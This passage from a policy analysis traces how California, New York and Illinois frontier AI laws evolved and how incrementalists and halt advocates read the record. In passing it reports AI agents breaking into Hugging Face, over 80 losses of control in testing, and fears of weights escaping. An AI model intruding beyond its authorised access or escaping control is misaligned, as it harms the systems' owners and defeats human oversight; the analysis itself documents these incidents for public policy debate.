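The earlier laws clearly influenced SB 315. Its drafters copied most of the text from the California and New York laws, and the Secure AI Project, which helped shape it, had co-sponsored SB 53. OpenAI's change of position also fits the theory that a modest law makes a stronger one easier to accept. By 2026 the company already had to publish a framework and follow it, so requiring an audit of that framework added less than all of SB 1047 would have. OpenAI may also have supported SB 315 because it expected something worse from Congress or another state. Its public statements don't rule that out.

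The audit requirement came from earlier proposals that were not enacted: SB 1047, the July 2025 version of SB 53 and an early draft of the RAISE Act. SB 53 gave Illinois a framework for auditors to check, but it was supporters of stricter rules who had kept proposing audits. Illinois's law therefore drew on both modest and ambitious bills, which complicates the choice between them.

Nothing the sponsors said at the signing suggests that they had learned anything from filings under SB 53. Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the House, said the harms were no longer theoretical, citing what he called the first AI-inspired mass shooting, an attack on a water utility, and Mythos, a model that Anthropic had judged too powerful a cyberweapon to release. Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Governor Pritzker both blamed Congress for failing to act. SB 53 thus seems to have helped by providing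 a text and allies, rather than the evidence that disclosure was meant to produce, according to the California Report.

Growing alarm about AI before July is a third possible cause. In June Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that it was time "to go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation". He wanted outside experts to test the most capable models, and the government to block the release of any that failed, as it does with unsafe aircraft. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 nine months earlier. Amodei wrote that risks he had once considered abstract were now "clearly here", which suggests that the models themselves prompted his call for stronger rules, rather than experience with the law.

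California's auditor laws also began before the incidents. AB 1405 passed the Assembly in June 2025, but a Senate committee shelved it that August, according to FastDemocracy. By 17 June 2026, McNerney and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan had announced a plan to combine it with SB 813, as reported in MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026).

The incidents may have helped the two bills pass. SB 813 cleared the Senate 31–7 in January. At the end of August it passed the Assembly 67–6, and no senator opposed it in the Senate's final vote, though LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) gives the number in favour as both 37 and 39. Legislators had just removed the commission that business groups disliked, so fear of AI, a milder bill, or both could explain the extra votes. If the incidents increased support, legislators didn't use that support to require audits.

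Senator Jerry McNerney gave both explanations when Newsom signed the bill. In his office's announcement, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, he pointed to news from "just this week" about the threat from powerful AI systems and agents, and said the law carried out a main recommendation of the governor's expert panel. The panel had reported in June 2025, well before that news, so it is the more plausible source of the policy. In a statement reported in MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026), Newsom mentioned "the scale and potential consequences of this technology" and called for action from every level of government.

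The incidents are a much better explanation for OpenAI's August request, which described almost exactly what OpenAI's agents had done. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for mandatory disclosure of such attacks, and OpenAI asked for stronger rules eighteen days later.

Illinois is therefore the clearest case so far of a first law contributing to a stronger one. It meets two parts of the test for the incremental strategy, because it adds an outside check and draws on the text and supporters of the earlier laws. It doesn't show that information from those laws, or the offices that administer them, led legislators to act.

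### How far AI advanced between the laws

Whether the steps came quickly enough depends partly on how fast AI was improving. One common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that a model can complete about half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time by Britain's AI Security Institute and by Anthropic are longer, at about four months, and the British one uses a stricter 80 percent success rate. Dividing the time between legal steps by the doubling time gives the number of doublings in each period.

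| Period | Months | Doublings at 89 days | Doublings at four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047's introduction (7 February 2024) to SB 53 taking effect (1 January 2026) | 22.8 | 7.8 | 5.7 |
| SB 1047's introduction to the start of Illinois's audit duty (1 January 2028) | 46.8 | 16.0 | 11.7 |
| Illinois's signing (6 July 2026) to the start of its audit duty | 17.9 | 6.1 | 4.5 |

The time horizon would have grown about 220-fold at the faster rate and 52-fold at the slower one between the introduction of California's first bill, SB 1047, and the day its disclosure law, SB 53, took effect. METR's January 2026 table shows about a 90-fold increase, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which was still a leading model when Wiener introduced SB 1047, to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out shortly before SB 53 took effect. METR later lowered some recent values by up to 20 percent.

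The projections to 2028 are far less reliable. Sixteen doublings would multiply the time horizon by about 65,000, from ten minutes to more than five years of full-time work. With 11.7 doublings, it would grow by a factor of about 3,300, to about fourteen weeks. METR already considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and nobody knows whether the trend will continue.

The time horizon also measures success mainly on software tasks, so a model with twice the time horizon isn't necessarily twice as likely to cause a catastrophe. A law doesn't become obsolete with each doubling either, because a duty to assess every new model automatically covers more capable ones. A fixed threshold, such as 10^26 operations, can become outdated. The calculation is most useful for showing how much AI could change before a duty begins.

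By that measure, the start dates matter as much as the votes. The Illinois bill had been dormant since April 2025 when legislators revived it on 7 May 2026, and both houses passed it within three weeks. Developers then got almost eighteen months before the audit duty begins, more than a third of the period since SB 1047's introduction. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required audits from January 2026. The Illinois requirement starts two years later, or six to eight doublings.

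The delay between signing and implementation has also grown. SB 53 took effect three months after Newsom signed it, and the amended RAISE Act will take effect nine months after Hochul signed it. Illinois's audits start after eighteen months, and California's register of auditors isn't due until almost 28 months after Newsom signed AB 1405, though he has ordered agencies to speed up some of the work. The delays are longer partly because stronger duties need more preparation. Unlike disclosures, audits require trained auditors.

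## How incrementalists and halt advocates read the record

Wiener, Encode and Anthropic all presented SB 53 in 2025 as a sensible start. By September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, all three thought the country needed much more, although Anthropic had reached that view before the intrusion. Halt advocates want the development of superintelligent AI stopped. Few of them seem to have commented on the 2025 laws, so their opinion of those laws is harder to tell.

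### What supporters said before the intrusion

Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, made a modest claim for the bill, saying in a release from Encode that it ensured "visibility into how AI developers are keeping their AI systems secure". The law has delivered some of that visibility through frameworks and system cards, though readers can seldom check the claims in them.

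When Newsom signed SB 53, Sunny Gandhi of Encode called it a win for California and the AI industry and praised its "adaptability and flexible framework", according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53*. The law has not proved very adaptable, since legislators apparently hadn't strengthened its duties by late November 2026, even after the Hugging Face intrusion.

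Encode had also praised the RAISE Act in June 2025, when Adam Billen, its vice president of public policy, said New York's legislature was "proactively safeguarding New Yorkers from AI harms" (quoted in IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*). At that point the bill still banned unreasonably risky releases, so his statement doesn't endorse the version that takes effect in 2027.

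Senator Wiener was more cautious. At the signing of SB 53 he spoke of "commonsense guardrails to understand and reduce risk", according to IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*. In February 2026 he told a conference that it was too soon to judge a law that had been in effect for a month, Broadband Breakfast reported. He also said that companies' opposition showed the legislation was "actually doing something". Their opposition is weak evidence of that, because companies can object just as readily to useless paperwork.

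Others who favour regulation disagreed with Wiener's view that SB 53 would make a good national standard. Three months earlier, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had objected in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could in effect declare that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks and still comply. The group preferred the RAISE Act, which at the time required reasonable safety protocols, but New York had dropped that requirement by March 2026.

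When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it contrasted disclosure with "the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It preferred federal rules but argued that AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington". These are practical reasons to start with transparency, which a state can require quickly and without writing particular technical methods into law.

Anthropic's view of what should come next changed in June 2026. Besides Amodei's call to go beyond transparency, the company asked that month for a verifiable way to pause development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Anthropic had dropped its own pledge to pause only four months earlier. The two positions are compatible if the company would not pause alone but would pause alongside rivals whose compliance it could check. By mid-September, Amodei and OpenAI's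 chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that AI development needed to slow down, ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

### The September 2026 call for a pacing agreement

On 3 September 2026 the main sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws asked AI companies to slow down together. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), Wiener, Alex Bores, Andrew Gounardes, Daniel Didech and Mary Edly-Allen called on all frontier developers to set up a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework at once. The companies would negotiate the framework jointly, in a form outsiders could verify, and work together until progress on safety and alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) had clearly overtaken the race to make AI systems more capable.

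METR had published its findings about the intrusion the week before the lawmakers called for an industry-wide safety pact. The call also came as OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

The sponsors described their laws as the three strongest of their kind enacted by American states "(so far)". Yet they wrote that coordinated efforts to pace AI development were "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe". None of their laws requires a company to slow down or coordinate with its rivals, so the sponsors don't seem to believe that these laws, including the Illinois audits, can prevent a catastrophe without further measures. Their reason was that they expected AI to advance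 faster than "the current speed of government action". The legislators who have done the most to regulate AI gradually therefore accepted the same objection that critics of gradual regulation make.

They did not give up on legislation. Bores and colleagues wrote that the agreement would not replace action by states, the federal government or international bodies. Wiener also stopped short of calling for a complete pause. He told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle" because anyone can already download and alter open models, many of them developed overseas. This is a good argument that existing models cannot be recalled, but a weaker one against limiting the next generation of the most advanced models, which only a few companies can afford to train.

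The remedy is an odd choice for these legislators. Wiener had promoted SB 53 as a way to turn voluntary commitments into legal duties, and a year later he was asking for another voluntary commitment. The statement sets no deadline, no measure of when safety has caught up and no penalty for a company that refuses. It doesn't mention antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. But Wiener had few faster options because California's legislative session had just ended.

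The sponsors risked little by signing the statement, and Wiener was campaigning for Congress at the time, so they may have exaggerated to get attention. But their concession is more believable because politicians usually want credit for their laws and have little reason to admit that those laws fall short.

The companies' first joint commitment afterwards was the White House accord of 29 September. None of the terms reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* would slow development.

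Another group of incrementalists considered the same summer's events and kept its earlier view. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) welcomed SB 53 for filling "a void Congress has left open". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues acknowledged in Carnegie's November 2026 report on implementing the law that risks once considered hypothetical had become documented concerns, and they expected such incidents to become more frequent and consequential. They still called SB 53 "a critical first step" and, unlike the legislators, didn't propose a pacing agreement in their summary.

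### Supporters who regret the SB 1047 veto

Some supporters of SB 53 now say California should have enacted the earlier, stricter bill. Wiener told Mission Local that critics had called him and his allies "doomers" and dismissed their warnings as science fiction. "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong," he said. Bores also called the veto of the earlier bill a mistake, comparing AI to national security, where governments plan for an attack before it happens.

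A former OpenAI employee told the same outlet that SB 1047 would "very roughly" have sped up state AI policy by two years. The dates for audits support this estimate, since Illinois's requirement starts two years after SB 1047's would have. But the delay resulted from the veto rather than from SB 53, because Newsom had already rejected the stronger bill when Wiener introduced the weaker one.

Representative Ro Khanna stands by his opposition to SB 1047, but he wants a federal AI Safety Institute that would regulate reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that he blames for the intrusion. That would give officials authority over how companies train their models, which goes well beyond SB 53.

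### Dean Ball's case for disclosure

Dean Ball, a policy writer who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, supported disclosure but did not want it to lead to much more. In Marginal Revolution's *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (April 2024), he described the scenarios in SB 1047 as "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law". He was referring to models that commit crimes by themselves and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage, and to model weights that "escape" from data centres. The intrusion made the first scenario much harder to dismiss, although the damage was limited and no weights escaped.

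After the veto, Ball told a Lawfare podcast that transparency about safety plans was "just a good idea in general for the industry". In September 2025 he put the chance that Newsom would sign SB 53 that month at about 75 percent, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. He doubted the bill would ease the public's main worries about AI, but added "that doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing".

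Ball then drafted his own federal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025). It would have required transparency from frontier developers and created a three-year national "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of state rules. *Be It Enacted*, the Hyperdimensional newsletter post that presented the plan, calls it a proposal for federal preemption. If Congress had passed it in late 2025, the learning period would have lasted until about late 2028 and probably blocked the Illinois audit requirement, depending on the exact scope of the preemption. Ball's proposal shows that someone can welcome a disclosure law and still want to delay further regulation.

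Ball joined OpenAI on 6 July 2026 (Foundation for American Innovation, *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures*, 2026), just before the intrusion. He argued publicly for SB 53 and for preemption, and advised on Carnegie's November report, before taking that job, so this work is not evidence of how he or OpenAI sees the law after the incidents.

### What halt advocates said

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank, supported both gradual laws and a ban. In *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation*, published on 3 October 2025, it called SB 53 "a landmark moment" but noted that more work remained. That same month, the institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Governments would lift the prohibition only with broad scientific agreement that the work would be safe and controllable, and with strong public support,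 according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*. In the newsletter *RAISE-ing the Bar for AI Companies*, the institute also urged its New York readers to support the RAISE Act.

Kleinman exaggerated how much SB 53 does when he compared its protections to those for medicines, aircraft and sandwich shops. American regulators must approve a new medicine or aircraft design before a company can sell it, but no official has to approve a frontier model. His support for the law still shows that a person can want a ban and see a disclosure law as progress towards it.

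A search found no comments on SB 53, the RAISE Act or the European code from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), its best-known writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, or the campaign groups PauseAI and ControlAI, though it may have missed some. Their support for a halt is not enough to conclude that they dismissed the laws.

MIRI believes that researchers are not on track to solve alignment before the leading companies build superintelligence. In 2023 its chief executive nonetheless recommended a few smaller measures to the US Senate that he said could be "important stepping stones" towards dealing with the risk (Bourgon, in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*). He was discussing different proposals from the 2025 laws, however, and a disclosure law might not have met his standard for a useful step.

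Hamid Ekbia, who directs an institute on autonomous systems at Syracuse University and is outside the halt movement, came closest to stating the ceiling reading. *California's AI Transparency Law 'Best We Could Hope For' in Current Climate* (Munoz, 2025) quotes him as saying that SB 53 was "perhaps the best that we could hope for" in the current anti-regulatory climate. He was describing the politics of October 2025, and Illinois passed a stronger law eight months later. The part of the ceiling reading about political limits therefore needs to be narrowed to a claim that the record hasn't disproved, such as that no state will restrict the release of a model.

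### Critics outside both camps

Some critics thought the laws went too far. In *Gov. Hochul Should VETO the RAISE Act*, NetChoice, a technology trade association, argued that the New York bill would punish developers for what criminals do with their models and violate free speech by compelling companies to publish statements. The free speech objection still applies because the final Act keeps the publication duties.

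Others worried less about SB 53 itself than about what might follow. Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* reported in September 2025 that AI companies saw the bill as the first step down a slippery slope. OpenAI warned legislators against creating "the CEQA of AI innovation", referring to the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, which began as a seemingly simple requirement to check that development didn't harm the environment and became a source of long court battles over building. Like the incrementalists, these opponents predicted that a modest law would grow, but they feared that growth. The libertarian Reason Foundation, by contrast, supported SB 53 because of its limited scope. In *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, it also worried about states passing conflicting rules.

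Critics also complained that the law suited large companies. An Ars Technica article, *California's newly signed AI law just gave Big Tech exactly what it wanted*, called its protections largely voluntary apart from basic reporting. That is fair about the content of the frameworks, which companies choose themselves, but SB 53 requires companies to follow what they write. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a blog post from October 2026, accused the signatories of the White House accord of writing future rules around the safety teams and audits they already have, so that smaller rivals would pay to catch up. The accusation fits SB 53 less well, because the law exempts smaller developers from most of its duties.

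Critics who thought SB 53 was too weak usually wanted better verification rather than a halt. *California's Disclosure Gambit*, a January 2026 article from Stanford Law School, argues that the law is not enough ("I don't think it is") and compares it with nuclear regulation, which relies on inspections, safety committees and monitoring.

In *Why do believers in AI regulation so often oppose targeted AI legislation?*, law professor Peter Salib was puzzled by writers who agree that AI could soon kill thousands or millions of people and that targeted rules are needed, but then oppose each actual bill. His main example was an article by Kevin Frazier against the RAISE Act. Salib is sceptical of AI regulation in general, so his complaint can't be explained by a liking for new rules.

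### The two arguments and the record

The incrementalists' best argument has three premises.

1. **No strict law could have passed in 2025.** Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and Hochul refused New York's stricter bill, but Newsom never had to decide on the July 2025 version of SB 53 with its later audits.
2. **A modest law makes a stronger one easier to pass.** Illinois reused the text and some of the supporters of earlier laws, though its sponsors cited news events rather than anything learned from companies' filings.
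3. **The later steps will arrive before the worst harm.** No AI catastrophe has happened yet, but the intrusion came before any American audit duty had taken effect, and the sponsors themselves now expect AI to outpace government.

If all three premises are true, legislators should pass the modest law now and seek stronger ones later. The first premise has fairly good support and the second has some, but even some incrementalists doubt the third.

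The best case for demanding a halt instead of gradual regulation needs four premises. It combines MIRI's general warning with the doubts about weak laws described earlier, and does not represent any group's verdict on SB 53.

1. **Companies will probably soon build AI that they can't control.** OpenAI reported more than 80 losses of control during testing in 2026, but these don't show when such a failure would become impossible to reverse.
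2. **A law that lets developers decide what risk is acceptable can't prevent this.** SB 53 neither prevented the Hugging Face intrusion nor required a report of it, though a disclosure law can still lead a company to fix some weaknesses.
3. **Only an enforced limit that also binds rivals can prevent it.** Anthropic's refusal to pause when a competitor is close behind suggests that companies won't stop alone, but nobody has yet tested such a limit.
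4. **Modest laws take attention away from that limit.** Calls to slow or stop AI development have become more common since SB 53 passed, so this is the premise with the least support.

If these premises hold, people worried about AI should campaign directly for a halt. Without the fourth premise, halt advocates could support disclosure laws and still demand a ban, as the Future of Life Institute did.

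### Time, binding limits and competition for attention

The two camps differ most over how much time remains. In a 2024 blog post, *In Support of SB 1047*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that laws of this kind help most if the dangers of AI grow gradually enough for governments to respond step by step. To someone who expects AI to improve itself suddenly and escape control, he wrote, even SB 1047 might look like "a piece of tissue paper in the path of an approaching tank". SB 53 would offer still less protection. The incidents of 2026 fit the gradual picture so far, because they gave officials a warning before anything irreversible happened. But they don't rule out a sudden leap, which could still follow a series of small warnings.

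The camps also disagree about whether disclosure can lead to binding limits. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed the Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act, which would forbid anyone to develop or deploy AI that surpasses human intelligence. His office quoted earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology became too dangerous. It accused the companies of not backing up these promises and presented the bill as a way to hold them to their word. Disclosure could help the case for a halt in this way, because a published promise gives legislators something to enforce. However, the companies made these promises voluntarily, not because of SB 53.

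Incrementalists may also have reason to oppose a stronger law. In *Congress Should Do Something* (July 2026), Bullock called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful overall as written because it would preempt so many state AI laws. His objection follows from the logic of gradual regulation. If each law is valuable partly because it allows the next one, a federal law that prevents states from acting has to be good enough to justify losing the laws they might have passed.

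The main evidence on whether modest laws displace demands for a halt is the timing of public campaigns. In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. They didn't ask for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Sanders proposed his ban that September. By mid-October, campaigners had launched Team Human, a movement demanding an international agreement to slow AI down, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #83*. SB 53 clearly didn't end such demands, but the incidents greatly strengthened them, and they might have grown even faster without the law.

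Displacement is easier to see among officials than among campaigners. When Mission Local asked about the SB 1047 veto after the intrusion, Newsom's spokesperson replied that the question "ignores that the Governor signed subsequent legislation in 2025". She used the modest law to answer criticism that he had vetoed the strict one. But Newsom signed the two auditor laws that same month, so SB 53 didn't stop him from approving further modest steps.
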